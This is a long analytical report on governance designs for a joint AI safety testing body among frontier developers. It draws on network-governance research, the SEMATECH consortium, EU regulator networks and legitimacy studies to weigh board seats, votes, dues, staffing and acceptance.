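An NAO was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, since rich networks could do without one and having one didn't make a new or unstable network succeed. The researchers concluded that administrative resources and money can substitute for each other. This is probably the most useful result for someone designing a body, but the evidence has weaknesses. Much of it came from people who ran the networks and may have thought well of them. Networks that failed within three years may also have closed before anyone could study them, which would make age look more helpful than it is.

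Studies of other kinds of network have given less support to centralisation. *Exploring the Determinants of Network Effectiveness* covered 22 neighbourhood networks of public, business and civic organisations in Beijing, and found that several different combinations of conditions worked equally well. *What Determines the Effectiveness of Neighborhood Governance Networks?*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, reports no support for a positive effect of centralisation. *Network Effectiveness in Context* examined which networks were associated with greater student achievement, and found that two of the three successful combinations included decentralised governance. One of those two involved larger networks with fewer resources, where the theory suggests a broker would do better.

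The broadest check on the theory is *Modes of network governance revisited*, by van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues (2023), which expands the review in van den Oord's thesis. They screened 1,357 articles that cited Provan and Kenis's paper and kept 184 empirical ones, about 85% of which were case studies. Health and social work was the most common subject, with 68 articles, and only 12 dealt with manufacturing, so most of the networks were probably less competitive than the AI industry.

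Only six of the 184 studies considered all four conditions, and some of those six were about forms of governance outside the original three. The results for each proposition were thin:

| Prediction | Evidence in the review by van den Oord and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Mismatched conditions make a form less effective | Seven studies discuss fit, and only one develops an explanation of how it works |
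| 2. Conditions for shared governance | One study partly supports the prediction about trust |
| 3. Conditions for a lead organisation | One study partly supports the predictions about trust and size, while another partly contradicts those about trust and goal consensus |
| 4. Conditions for an NAO | Two studies support the prediction explicitly and one implicitly, while one has mixed results |
| 7. Shared governance is flexible, brokers are stable | A few studies discuss the tension, but none of them concerns a purely shared network |
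| 8. Networks move towards brokers and NAOs | A few case histories, some of which go the other way |

Van den Oord and colleagues conclude that all eight of the original propositions "are still to be verified". The prediction for NAOs has the best support, but NAOs have also been studied the most. Among studies of a single form, 50 looked at an NAO, 35 at a lead organisation and 12 at shared governance. The 47 studies in the review that focused explicitly on effectiveness linked it more often to brokers than to shared governance, but the sample includes so few shared networks that this is weak evidence against shared governance.

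The study that contradicted the lead-organisation prediction took place in a developing country. Its author, Vasavada, attributed the result to the way organisations there depended on each other for resources. This suggests the theory overlooks that members may follow a leader they don't trust because it controls something they can't do without, such as money or, in AI, computing power.

The histories of individual networks are mixed as well. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions moved from informal shared governance to a lead organisation and then to an NAO, as proposition 8 predicts. Members of another network went through two periods of repairing trust and moved from a lead organisation to a hybrid of that and shared governance. A system for adapting to rising sea levels also became less centralised. Provan and Kenis claimed only that the path towards an NAO was likely,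 so a few reversals don't refute them, but founders can't rule out a move back towards shared governance.

Researchers also often found networks that didn't match any of the three forms. Van den Oord and colleagues classified 16 of the 184 studies as involving a hybrid and another 39 as involving some other arrangement. These counts may understate the mixing, because networks with a standard label often had unusual features. Some shared-governance networks had appointed a manager or a steering group, and some lead organisations held the role only temporarily. In the Universal Postal Union, through which countries coordinate their postal services, members set policy in a congress and standing committees, and an NAO carries it out. No study has focused on how the four conditions apply to hybrids, so the theory offers little help with the arrangements a designer might most want to consider.

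The choice still matters, despite the lack of evidence. Van den Oord and colleagues cite research by Reeves and Pudin (2022) on business ecosystems (groups of companies whose products depend on each other), which found that wrong governance choices were the largest single cause of failure, at 34%. The true share may be lower, because governance is easy to blame after a failure. Van den Oord and colleagues advise proceeding slowly and deliberately, and not copying the governance of a single organisation. The four conditions are still useful as questions to ask about a proposed network, as long as nobody treats the answers as conclusive.

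### Three developers

If the members are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, their small number favours shared governance. Three representatives can meet at short notice, and each has only two others to persuade.

The need for skills favours an NAO. The developers depend on each other in a joint test, which requires everyone to use the same harness. Governments and the public will also want somebody to answer for the group. However, Provan and Kenis were mainly concerned with skills that members lack. Frontier developers already employ people who can test AI models, but none can offer a tester whose employer has nothing to gain from the result.

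Neutrality may be the best reason for an NAO here, although it isn't one of the four conditions. Van den Oord and colleagues found several studies in which neutrality was critical to an NAO, including one of public safety networks, where an independent body helped agencies share data. The Safety House study can't show whether AI developers also need a neutral body. By its formula, a network with plenty of money could do without an NAO, but the study looked at crime-prevention agencies, which don't sell competing products.

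The planners seem to agree that a joint body is worth having, though they were undecided about whether it should test models itself. Provan and Kenis describe a similar level of agreement on goals among the members of a typical NAO. This favours an NAO, but only moderately, because the planners could turn out to disagree about more than the division of labour.

Trust is the hardest condition to judge because it depends on the task. The three companies might all trust each other to negotiate a definition of a safety incident in good faith, in which case the density is 1 because all three pairs trust each other. The same companies might refuse to show each other an unreleased model, which would make the density 0 for pre-deployment review. None of the three forms is supposed to work at zero. However, an NAO's members don't have to show each other their models. They only have to believe that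 the others will supervise the staff honestly, and a developer could reasonably trust a rival to do that as a board member without trusting it with a model.

A lead organisation looks like the worst choice for three direct competitors. Provan and Kenis's business examples mostly involve one powerful buyer or supplier surrounded by smaller companies, rather than equals who sell the same thing. Nvidia, a chip supplier, would fit that pattern better if it joined. But it earns more when developers train more models, so it would have a reason to prefer a lenient review.

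The best arrangement for three developers probably differs by task. They can write shared standards themselves, because they have the expertise and needn't reveal anything confidential. For joint tests and pre-deployment reviews, they should use a neutral body, or at least a jointly appointed evaluator with a small independent staff. They could divide the work as the Universal Postal Union does, with the developers agreeing on standards and an NAO applying them. This would also limit the damage if proposition 8 is right and the NAO proves hard to remove, because it would start with only the tasks that need it.

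### Fifteen developers

If the network grows to fifteen members, its size no longer favours shared governance. Fifteen is about twice the upper limit of the rule of thumb, and even the six signers of the White House accord would be at the edge of it. The need for skills remains high and may rise, since newcomers might include smaller companies without their own testing teams.

Trust density, the share of member pairs linked by trust, could fall sharply as the collaboration grows from three founders to fifteen members. Suppose the founders all trust each other, and each of the twelve newcomers trusts one founder and nobody else. Only 15 of the 105 pairs are then linked by trust, so the density drops from 1 to about 0.14. Reaching even 0.5 would require 53 such pairs.

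The choice also depends on whom the newcomers trust. If all twelve trust the same founder, that company belongs to 14 of the 15 trusting pairs. Provan and Kenis recommend a lead organisation when trust is low and centralised in this way. If the newcomers divide their trust equally among the founders, the density of trust is the same, but no company has the standing to lead.

Agreement also becomes harder as membership grows. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed test, three members will all accept it 73% of the time (0.9³), but fifteen will all accept it only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). In practice, members influence each other, so the drop would probably be less steep. But a network of fifteen would probably include Chinese developers and companies that publish their models for anyone to download, and these may want quite different things from a test.

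| Condition | Three developers | Fifteen developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Depends on the job; possibly high for standards and very low for reviews | Probably low; favours a lead organisation if one member has everyone's trust |
| Members | Favours shared governance | Favours an NAO |
| Goal consensus | Moderately high; favours an NAO | Probably lower; may favour a lead organisation |
| Need for network-level competencies | High; favours an NAO | High; favours an NAO |

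Growth is therefore a much stronger reason to reject shared governance than to choose an NAO. Fifteen members might have too little trust and consensus to supervise an NAO together, in which case the theory would recommend a lead organisation. A respected developer might be able to lead on standards, but most of the others would not accept a developer leading reviews, because it would see fourteen competitors' unreleased models.

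One solution is to have the members do less of the supervision, either by giving independent directors a majority or by having a government set up the body. Provan and Kenis warn, however, that an imposed form can fail when it doesn't suit the network. Another solution is to grow slowly. If three developers trust each other and a fourth joins that at first trusts only one of them, the density of trust is still 4/6, or 0.67, and the newcomer has time to get to know the other two before the next one joins. But slow growth would leave some developers outside for years, and their models could be as dangerous as the members'.

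## Writing the charter: board, votes, money and staff

Founders who decide on an NAO have to write its charter, which sets what the body may do, who belongs to it, who controls it and who pays for it. Much of the text is routine, but a few clauses largely determine whether one member, or all of them together, can make the body serve their own purposes.

Most of these clauses trade efficiency against inclusion. Joint decisions build trust, but they take longer the more members take part. Provan and Kenis predict that shared governance will favour inclusion, a lead organisation will favour efficiency, and an NAO will strike more of a balance but still lean towards efficiency (Proposition 5). Members who run a network together often start out enthusiastic but then burn out, leaving a few to do most of the work. A lead organisation relieves them of this work but may lose their commitment. An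 NAO compromises by dividing the work between board and staff, although members may come to see the staff as bureaucrats.

The charter therefore has to say which questions are important enough for the board. In a joint testing programme, the board could decide which dangers to test for, and the staff could maintain the test harness. If a board that meets quarterly had to approve every change to the harness, a simple repair might wait three months. If the staff chose the dangers, a developer might fail a test for a danger it had never agreed to include.

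### How rival chipmakers ran SEMATECH

American chipmakers faced similar choices in 1987. Japanese companies had been taking their customers, and the Defense Science Board had described the industry's decline as a possible threat to national security. In August the chipmakers incorporated SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") to improve how they made chips. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) lists 14 founding members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The by-laws prohibited SEMATECH from selling semiconductors, and members could still do any research they liked on their own. Unlike a pure NAO, SEMATECH carried out research as well as administering the collaboration.

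Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Department of Defense could match this with up to $100 million, which brought the budget to about $200 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for between 6 and 30 months. Only American-owned companies could join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese company with American operations. Irwin and Klenow say it was Hitachi, while Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, say it was NEC.

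*Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995), which draws on observation, interviews and archives, treats the consortium's early disorder and ambiguity as one of three main themes. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, had come out of retirement to run the consortium. His egalitarian style caused some chaos and frustrated the managers, according to MIT Technology Review (2011), but Browning thought it also held off bureaucracy by encouraging people to experiment.

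Members had a more lasting dispute over SEMATECH's purpose. It began by buying manufacturing equipment, experimenting with it and passing the results to members, but from about 1990 it increasingly paid equipment makers to develop better machines. Spending on projects with these suppliers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips.

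The dispute ended partly because the members who disagreed left SEMATECH. The consortium also reorganised under a new chief executive and adopted a new long-range plan in 1992. By then it had suspended a rule that had angered outsiders by making suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Members kept an option to acquire such equipment six to nine months before anyone else. In a 1991 survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, most member firms said they were generally satisfied, and several executives said that technology spread most easily through direct contact between people.

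### What the members gained

Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH made its members spend more or less on research. Members would probably spend more if it mainly committed them to research that benefited the whole industry, but could spend less if it mainly let them share results and drop duplicate projects. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American semiconductor firms between 1970 and 1993, controlling for each firm's age and past spending and for industry-wide swings. Membership was associated with a fall in research spending of 1% to 1.8% of sales. On the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, a fall of 1.4% comes to about $300 million a year.

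This figure already includes the dues. The six of 14 members in the sample would have paid at most $90 million in dues between them, so they would have cut their own research by up to $390 million. Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH worked mainly through sharing, but that sharing doesn't justify a subsidy, because companies that can save money by pooling research have every reason to do so without one.

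Flamm and Wang found serious problems with the estimate. They obtained some of the original data but couldn't reproduce many of the results. The published table had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets, and one reported fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms in the sample weren't directly involved in producing semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years, but the estimates remained imprecise and changed depending on which firms and years were included. They thought the data, if believable at all, suggested that members had reduced their research somewhat.

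They also rejected the conclusion about subsidies. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before they can develop their own products. If the preliminary work is too expensive, neither will start. Sharing it halves each company's cost, and both may then do research that neither would have started alone. Sharing can therefore increase research, and a change in total spending can't show whether public money was well spent.

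Flamm and Wang were certain only that many members valued SEMATECH, because those members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, and an AI body could seek the same evidence by letting its start-up grants run out. But continued payment would show only what the body was worth to developers, who might pay just as willingly for a reviewer that never found anything wrong.

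### Mandate and membership

A narrow mandate, such as maintaining one test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, is easy to agree on and to check, but the founders may have to renegotiate the charter when a new danger appears. A broad mandate, such as "promoting AI safety", lets the staff adapt but also lets whoever controls the board redirect the money. SEMATECH lost three members because it turned towards suppliers, though the change may have been wise.

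One compromise is to list the body's tasks and require a special vote to add a task or to move more than, say, a fifth of the budget between tasks. A shift on SEMATECH's scale would then need an open decision, and outvoted members would at least know what had changed. The charter should also say what the body may not do. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and an AI testing body should not sell models or advice on how to pass its tests.

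Membership can depend on an invitation from the founders or on published criteria. Invitation lets the founders choose companies they trust, but they can also use it to keep out a competitor. Published criteria are fairer and let an applicant see whether it qualifies, but companies will argue about where to set the threshold, and a threshold based on today's models will soon be out of date. Someone other than the founders should therefore be able to revise it.

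SEMATECH's nationality rule suited its original purpose of helping American industry. The consortium began working with foreign companies in the mid-1990s, and its successor, International SEMATECH, had eight American and five foreign members when Flamm and Wang wrote. An AI body that admitted only American developers would probably reach agreement sooner, but its tests would not cover DeepSeek's models unless DeepSeek volunteered them. The charter could let newcomers take part in tests immediately but vote only after a year, so that the body can grow without a sudden change in who controls it.

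### Seats and votes

The simplest board gives each member one seat. This treats members equally, but the board grows with the membership, and several small companies can commit the largest one to costs that they don't share. Founders can instead weight votes by dues, which makes large companies more willing to pay and small ones less willing to join. Large companies may have more influence even when votes are formally equal. Irwin and Klenow mention that larger firms reputedly had more say over SEMATECH's spending. Independent or public directors make it harder for members to capture the body together, but they usually know less about the technology, so they may depend on the staff or the developers for information.

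A group's power on the board depends on the voting rule as well as its number of seats. Suppose a board has 11 directors, of whom three represent the founders, four represent other members and four hold public seats. If a decision needs two thirds of the board, or eight votes, any four directors can block it.

| Directors voting together | Votes | Can pass a rule | Can block a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
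| Founders | 3 | No | No |
| Other members | 4 | No | Yes |
| Public seats | 4 | No | Yes |
| Founders and other members | 7 | No | Yes |
| Founders and public seats | 7 | No | Yes |
| Other members and public seats | 8 | Yes | Yes |

A rule needs eight votes, so the seven members cannot pass one without at least one public director. The public directors can block a rule by voting together, but the founders do not have enough votes to block one alone. If a simple majority of six were enough, the members could pass rules without any public director's vote. If unanimity were required, any one director could block a rule.

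The table also shows that if each group always votes together, the founders' three votes never change the result. A rule passes when the other members and the public directors both want it, and fails when either group objects. The founders' votes can affect the result only when one of those groups is divided. Companies that expect to pay most of the costs may not accept this once they notice it, so it is better to work through the voting combinations before anyone signs the charter.

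Small differences in the charter's wording can let the members pass a rule without any public support. If the charter requires two thirds of the votes cast and one public director misses the meeting, ten directors vote and the seven members have enough votes on their own. Requiring two thirds of all directors entitled to vote, present or not, prevents this.

The outcome when a vote fails also matters. Suppose the staff find that a model is dangerous. If they need eight votes to publish the finding, the founders and one other member can suppress it. If they may publish unless eight directors object, even all seven members cannot stop them. The public seats are a safeguard only if the members don't choose who fills them. A government, a university or a panel of outside experts could appoint these directors, though each would have its own preferences.

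### Dues

Equal dues are simple and give no member special leverage, but they are a heavy burden for small companies. Dues proportional to revenue are easier for small companies to afford but make the body depend on its largest member. For example, suppose five developers with 50, 25, 15, 5 and 5% of their combined revenue need to fund a $40 million budget. With proportional dues, the largest pays $20 million, half the budget.

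The founders could decide that no member may pay more than 30% of the budget, which is $12 million. This leaves $8 million of the largest member's share for the others to cover. If they divide it in proportion to revenue, the second company's bill rises from $10 million to $14 million. That is above the cap, so it pays $12 million too, and the three smallest companies divide the remaining $16 million.

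| Member | Share of revenue | Proportional dues | Dues with a 30% cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $20m | $12m | −40% |
| B | 25% | $10m | $12m | +20% |
| C | 15% | $6m | $9.6m | +60% |
| D | 5% | $2m | $3.2m | +60% |
| E | 5% | $2m | $3.2m | +60% |

If A left, the body would now lose 30% of its income instead of half. But D and E now pay 60% more, and for each dollar of revenue they pay about 2.7 times as much as A. SEMATECH's limits on dues had a similar effect. A company with $3 billion in semiconductor sales paid 0.5% of that amount, while one with $50 million paid 2%. Executives of smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work in Austin for a year or more.

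Irwin and Klenow use a simple model that helps show which members are likely to stay. They suppose that each dollar of joint research replaces a fraction θ of a dollar of a member's own research. A member that pays a share *s* of the total budget then saves money if θ is greater than *s*. With 14 equal members and matching public money, each SEMATECH member would have paid 1/28 of the budget, so it would have saved money if each dollar of joint research replaced more than about 3.6 cents of the member's own research. Without the public money, the threshold would have been about 7.1 cents.

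A five-member AI body has a harder task. Under proportional dues, A gains only if each dollar of joint testing saves it more than 50 cents. The cap lowers that threshold to 30 cents for A and raises it from 5 cents to 8 for D and E. On this reasoning, the cap does much more to keep A than to drive out D and E. But the model leaves out benefits such as greater public trust, and a small company may be unable to find an extra $1.2 million even if it would eventually recover it.

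Another option is to cap A's dues at $12 million, leave the other four companies' dues unchanged and get the missing $8 million from a government or a foundation. That donor would provide 20% of the budget, less than A or B but enough to have influence. Whoever pays, the body is safer if members commit to several years of dues in advance, because a member that renews annually can wait to see how its model fares before deciding whether to pay.

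### Staff

Borrowed employees bring current knowledge and take what they learn back to their employers, which was much of the attraction of SEMATECH. AI companies may find this even more useful because testing methods change so quickly. But the employers still decide these employees' pay and promotion, so the employees may not want to embarrass them, even if nobody has told them to be lenient.

Whether borrowed staff are suitable also depends on the type of work. SEMATECH's engineers developed manufacturing methods that every member could use, and did not evaluate members' products. Borrowed staff could similarly help build a shared AI test. They are poorly suited to reviewing models before release, because they would see a competitor's unreleased model and then return to work on their own company's next one.

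A cap on dues also does little good if the largest member supplies most of the experts. At SEMATECH's ratio, an AI body with 40 technical staff would have 22 on loan. If A lent 11 of them and recalled them after a quarrel, the body would lose more than a quarter of its technical staff in one day. The charter could limit the number of people from any one company, as well as its share of the dues.

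Permanent staff are more independent, but they are expensive and may fall behind the companies they examine. They may also be tempted to favor a company they hope to work for later. A waiting period before they can join one reduces that temptation, but a long one would put off many good candidates. Hiring very few people avoids some of these problems but creates a worse one, because the body must then ask developers to run the tests and explain the results. A developer that does this for long enough may end up controlling the review, even if it never wins a vote.

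### Conflicts of interest

The mildest conflict-of-interest rule requires directors and staff to disclose their interests, but they can still act on them. A stricter rule bars them from decisions that affect those interests. SEMATECH's board included a representative of the equipment and materials suppliers, and by 1991 more than half of the budget was going into projects with equipment makers. The supplier seat may not have caused this, because the chipmakers also wanted better equipment. Even so, directors should not vote on money for companies they represent.

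Barring a director from a vote changes the number of votes needed to pass a decision. Suppose one member's director on the board of 11 must sit out. Ten directors can still vote, so a two-thirds majority takes seven votes, and the other six members' directors still need a public director's vote to reach it. If a public director sits out instead, perhaps because she owns shares in the company involved, the threshold is also seven, but the seven members' directors can reach it alone. Each public director therefore needs a substitute.

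When the board considers a particular model, the developer's competitors have a conflict of interest too, because they would benefit from a delay. If every director from a competing company sat out, only the four public directors might be left. Keeping individual results from the full board would be simpler. The board could approve the method, the staff could apply it, and the public directors or an outside panel could hear appeals.

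### Exit and dissolution

SEMATECH's members could leave after giving two years' notice. Letting members leave at once allows them to punish a body that wastes their money, but it also allows a developer to resign on the day it expects a bad result. A long notice period protects the budget and gives the staff time to find other funding. In the example with capped dues, two years' notice from A would secure $24 million in dues. But an unhappy member may obstruct the board during those two years. The charter could let departing members vote only on matters that affect them before they leave, and require them to complete any review already under way.

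Members can plan dissolution more easily before the body has assets to fight over. If leftover money goes back to the members, they have a reason to close a body that has built up a large reserve. If it goes to a successor or a university, members may try to prevent a reserve from building up. An AI body would also hold confidential reports and own secret test questions, which lose their value if developers can train their models on them. The charter should name someone to keep or destroy each.

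A fixed end date makes everyone ask whether the body is still useful. The US government initially promised SEMATECH funding for only five years, and Irwin and Klenow cite reports of an implicit understanding that the funding would stop after ten if the consortium succeeded. But if a body closes unless its members renew it, those who dislike its findings can end it by doing nothing. A safer charter sets an end date for the body's current structure but keeps the existing rules in force until members agree on new ones.

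### Who gets their way

Founders rarely choose each clause on its merits, because they have to bargain over it. *The power dynamics of mandated network administrative organizations* (Saz-Carranza, Salvador Iborra and Albareda, 2016) traces this bargaining in two networks of national regulators in the European Union, one for telecoms and one for energy. Both were mandated, meaning an outside authority required the members to take part. Few studies follow networks over time. Of the 184 that van den Oord and colleagues reviewed, 142 used data from a single point in time.

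The study defines one side's power as the other side's dependence on it, so a regulator has power over the European Commission to the extent that the Commission needs something from it. The researchers interviewed about two dozen people and examined letters, proposals and laws. According to *Holding the Stick at Both Ends*, a thesis by Salvador Iborra that includes the study, the Commission complained in 2006 that the telecoms regulators were applying European rules inconsistently. The regulators responded by creating a secretariat of four people. The Commission then proposed a much stronger body with more than 100 employees and an administrative board of six members chosen by the Commission and six by the national governments.

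The regulators lobbied the European Parliament and the governments against this. BEREC, the body that emerged in 2009, had only 18 employees at the time of the study. The regulators controlled both of its boards, and the Commission had one of the 28 votes on the board that handled administration. One regulator recalled the fear that BEREC's office might become an instrument of the Commission.

The energy regulators also bargained, but they accepted a stronger body. Their agency, ACER, had about 40 employees and could settle disputes about cross-border energy connections. The regulators didn't dominate its administrative board, but they made sure its director would follow their instructions and not the Commission's.

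The researchers attribute the difference to how much the regulators depended on each other and on outsiders. Electricity and gas cross borders through expensive physical links, so the energy regulators needed each other more. They were also less independent of their governments, and they faced powerful energy companies, against which the Commission was a useful ally. The researchers propose that members who depend more on each other and on outsiders will accept a larger staff, broader tasks and shared control of the director. They offer this as an alternative to Provan and Kenis's view that networks move through predictable stages as they grow.

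Two networks are too few to confirm the idea, but it is a good guide to where negotiators of an AI charter can expect trouble. Developers may endorse a joint reviewer in principle and then fight over who can dismiss its director, how many people it can hire and which tasks it can take on. Hiring limits matter because members could give the reviewer a broad mandate and still keep its staff too small to carry it out.

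Hard bargaining may also affect the body after it opens. *Power and conflict in network governance*, based on two Israeli networks, suggests that adversarial tactics lead to exclusive NAOs and cooperative tactics to inclusive ones. The European regulators had to belong to their networks whatever the charter said. AI developers who join voluntarily have more bargaining power because they can threaten to walk away, at least until a government makes membership compulsory or customers insist on it.

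## Winning acceptance from members and outsiders

An NAO that developers join voluntarily can't fine them or stop a release. It depends on members to send good engineers, on funders to pay for what members won't, and on everyone else to believe its results. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) describes legitimacy as a way to explain how organisations gain support and secure the resources they need to survive. A testing body also needs deference, meaning that people act on its findings without redoing the work. Without deference, a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon would be just one more opinion for the developer and the government to check for themselves.

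*Legitimacy Building in a Whole Supply Network during its Formation Phase* (Suominen, 2017) cites Gebert-Persson and Káptalan-Nagy's argument that trust requires direct experience of a partner, whereas legitimacy can rest on reputation and usually comes first. Developers can therefore accept a new body before they have dealt with it, if they think well of its director or design.

### Where acceptance comes from

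Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy by why people grant it. People grant pragmatic legitimacy out of self-interest, as when a developer supports a joint test because it is cheaper than building its own. They grant moral legitimacy because they judge that the body is doing the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being easy to understand and taken for granted. Few airlines question whether aircraft should be inspected, and an AI testing body would be in a strong position if developers came to see model reviews the same way.

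According to Suominen's summary, Kumar and Das argue that in business alliances, pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on self-interest, matters most while partners are negotiating. Moral legitimacy matters then too, but becomes critical once the partners are working together and need to predict each other's behaviour. Cognitive legitimacy, which means being taken for granted, usually comes later, so a new body can't expect to start with it. One kind of legitimacy can also make up for another. Komiya et al. (2024) found that high moral and cognitive legitimacy promoted collaboration in a network of firms even though its pragmatic legitimacy was low. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where a developer may lose more than it gains from a careful review.

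Political scientists classify legitimacy by what people judge rather than why they approve. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from fair and open procedure. An AI oversight body could earn input legitimacy by giving public representatives real votes, and throughput legitimacy by applying the same rules to Google as to a small company. It would have to find dangerous models to earn output legitimacy.

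Results are the most convincing of these, but they take a long time to appear. Suppose the body reviews 24 models a year and one model in 50 is dangerous. There is a 62% chance (0.98²⁴) that none of the first year's models is dangerous. In that case, an excellent reviewer and one that would miss every dangerous model could have identical records. In its early years, the body will therefore have to rely mostly on its membership and procedures, even though these are the easiest to make look good.

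### What happened to two networks of wood-products firms

The best evidence on how an NAO gains acceptance comes from the two American wood-products networks mentioned earlier. *Legitimacy building in the evolution of small-firm multilateral networks* (Human and Provan, 2000) followed both over time and compared how they built legitimacy. The study covered 19 active firms in one network, which it called Alphanet, and 23 in the other, Betanet. The firms were small or medium-sized, and formal networks were new to their industry.

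Human and Provan first examined each network's starting conditions: how densely the firms were already connected, whether pairs of firms had more than one kind of tie, and how interested state legislators and public funding agencies were in the industry. According to Suominen's comparison, neither group of firms was much used to cooperating. Betanet's industry already had a strong reputation with outsiders, and the network's early support came from them. Alphanet's industry had a weak reputation, so that network's early support came from its own firms.

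Alphanet then concentrated on its members, expecting outside recognition to follow gradually. Betanet started with outsiders, expecting its members to see the point of working together once it had attracted money and customers.

Human and Provan found that people had to accept three separate things about a network:

- The network as a form. Members and funders have to understand what a network is and why anyone would want one. For AI developers, this would mean accepting that competitors can properly test their models together.
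- The network as an entity. This particular network needs a recognisable identity, so that a minister or a customer knows whom to call.
- The network as interaction. Members have to regard dealing with each other as a normal way to do business. In a network of competitors, this can mean accepting dozens of new relationships.

The first two mattered most while the networks were forming, and the third became more important as they grew. The NAO established the first mainly through its own actions and credibility. An incompetent director can therefore discredit the idea of joint testing as well as one organisation.

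Both networks later ran into trouble. According to Suominen, Alphanet had not persuaded outsiders that a network was a sensible way to organize, and Betanet had not persuaded its own members of this. Both also struggled to convince firms that they should work together. Provan and Kenis call the result a "legitimacy crisis" caused by neglecting one side. Possible remedies included replacing the director, seeking government grants, changing the membership criteria and doing more to meet members' needs. One network survived and the other dissolved.

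Human and Provan concluded that a network eventually needs legitimacy with both members and outsiders, but should secure one before pursuing both. They considered it critical to build legitimacy with members early. This implies that Betanet, which had started with outsiders, was the network that dissolved.

Provan and Kenis suggest why outside success may not win over members. Work that raises a network's reputation often benefits the network as a whole but does little for individual members. It can even annoy them, because the staff take over relationships with funders and officials that members used to handle. A developer's policy team might resent learning from the news that the NAO's director had briefed a minister on its behalf. But outside recognition can also strengthen members' commitment by making the network look viable, so Betanet's theory wasn't unreasonable.

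Four Dutch health care networks offer some further support for starting with members. Suominen reports van Raaij's finding that only the networks that members had started themselves, and that professionals and managers strongly accepted, could sustain their own activities. But members may start networks mainly where cooperation is already easy, in which case those good conditions might explain both the early acceptance and much of the success.

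### Can an NAO satisfy both sides at once?

Provan and Kenis generalised the wood-products findings in their proposition 6. They expect shared governance to favour internal legitimacy, because everyone takes part, and a lead organisation to favour external legitimacy, because it can lend the network its own reputation. An NAO can address both, because its staff can represent the network to outsiders and its board represents the members. But they think it will usually address one at a time, because each takes a lot of attention. In the wood-products networks, the switch from one to the other came only after a crisis.

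Two cases are too few to support a prediction this broad. They also suggested the idea, so they can't be used to test it. Even if Human and Provan had drawn them at random from all NAOs, they would prove little, because two random picks would both work in sequence a quarter of the time if only half of all NAOs did. Betanet also had a better-regarded industry and more outside support from the start, so it is hard to know how much its strategy contributed to the outcome. And both networks had NAOs, so comparing them can't show that other forms of governance behave differently. Provan and Kenis acknowledge an "absence of empirical research" on how these tensions play out.

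Suominen's own case is a partial counterexample. She spent three years interviewing and observing a publicly funded network of 20 to 26 Finnish maritime organisations. Many already knew each other, and both members and outsiders supported the project from the start. Its NAO built internal and external legitimacy at the same time, and potential customers abroad came to treat the network almost as a brand.

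The network still failed at its main goal of entering foreign markets together. The terms of its public grant prohibited commercial activity, so members developed joint training instead and never wrote a strategy for selling anything. They liked the training but complained that the results were hypothetical. Some had acted more as observers than as participants. When the project ended and the NAO stopped arranging meetings, members no longer discussed market entry as a whole network, although the training continued for a while.

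An NAO can therefore build acceptance among members and outsiders at the same time, at least when members have cooperated before and someone else is paying. But that acceptance didn't keep members in contact after the staff left. Similarly, an AI body that spent its first grant on conferences and principles might be popular with both groups but have nothing to keep it going when the grant ran out.

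There is little other evidence to settle the matter. In November 2016, Suominen searched three databases of business research for titles that combined "network" or "alliance" with "legitimacy" and similar words. She got 69 hits, including duplicates, and kept four works. Only Human and Provan's dealt with the legitimacy of a whole network. A title search would miss studies that used other terms, and researchers have published more since. But Farooqi and Knox (2025), in *Maintaining Collective Legitimacy During Crisis*, still found little research on how governance networks keep their legitimacy when their surroundings change.

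### Trust between unequal parties

Ansell and Gash's 137 cases provide more evidence, though less closely matched, on how hostile groups come to accept a joint process. Many concerned disputes over natural resources in the United States. Ansell and Gash describe a cycle in which people meet face to face, begin to trust each other, commit themselves to the process and develop a shared understanding of the problem. Early results, or "small wins", encourage them to continue. A broken promise can reverse the cycle by confirming old suspicions. If the parties have a history of hostility, Ansell and Gash advise organisers to set aside time to repair trust, and not to start if they can't.

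Unequal resources are another obstacle, because stronger participants can manipulate the process when weaker ones lack the time or expertise to take part properly. Ansell and Gash conclude that organisers then have to strengthen the weaker side. A civil society group with two employees can't assess a long technical report in a week, even if it has a seat on the board. An AI body could pay for an independent adviser to help such a group and send it documents a month ahead.

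A strong developer also has less reason to compromise with the other members if it can get a better deal by appealing to the White House. Ansell and Gash recommend persuading courts, legislators and officials in advance to respect the forum's decisions. For AI, this might mean asking a government to say beforehand how it will use the body's findings.

The right kind of leader depends on these starting conditions. Where trust is low but power is fairly equal and everyone has a reason to take part, Ansell and Gash favour an "honest broker", such as a professional mediator. Where power or incentives are very unequal, they think a respected leader from within the group is more likely to succeed. Three large AI developers would probably fit the first case. Adding small companies and civil society groups would bring them closer to the second, but the body would lose its neutrality if its leader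 came from one of the developers. A former official or academic whom all sides already respect may be the best compromise.

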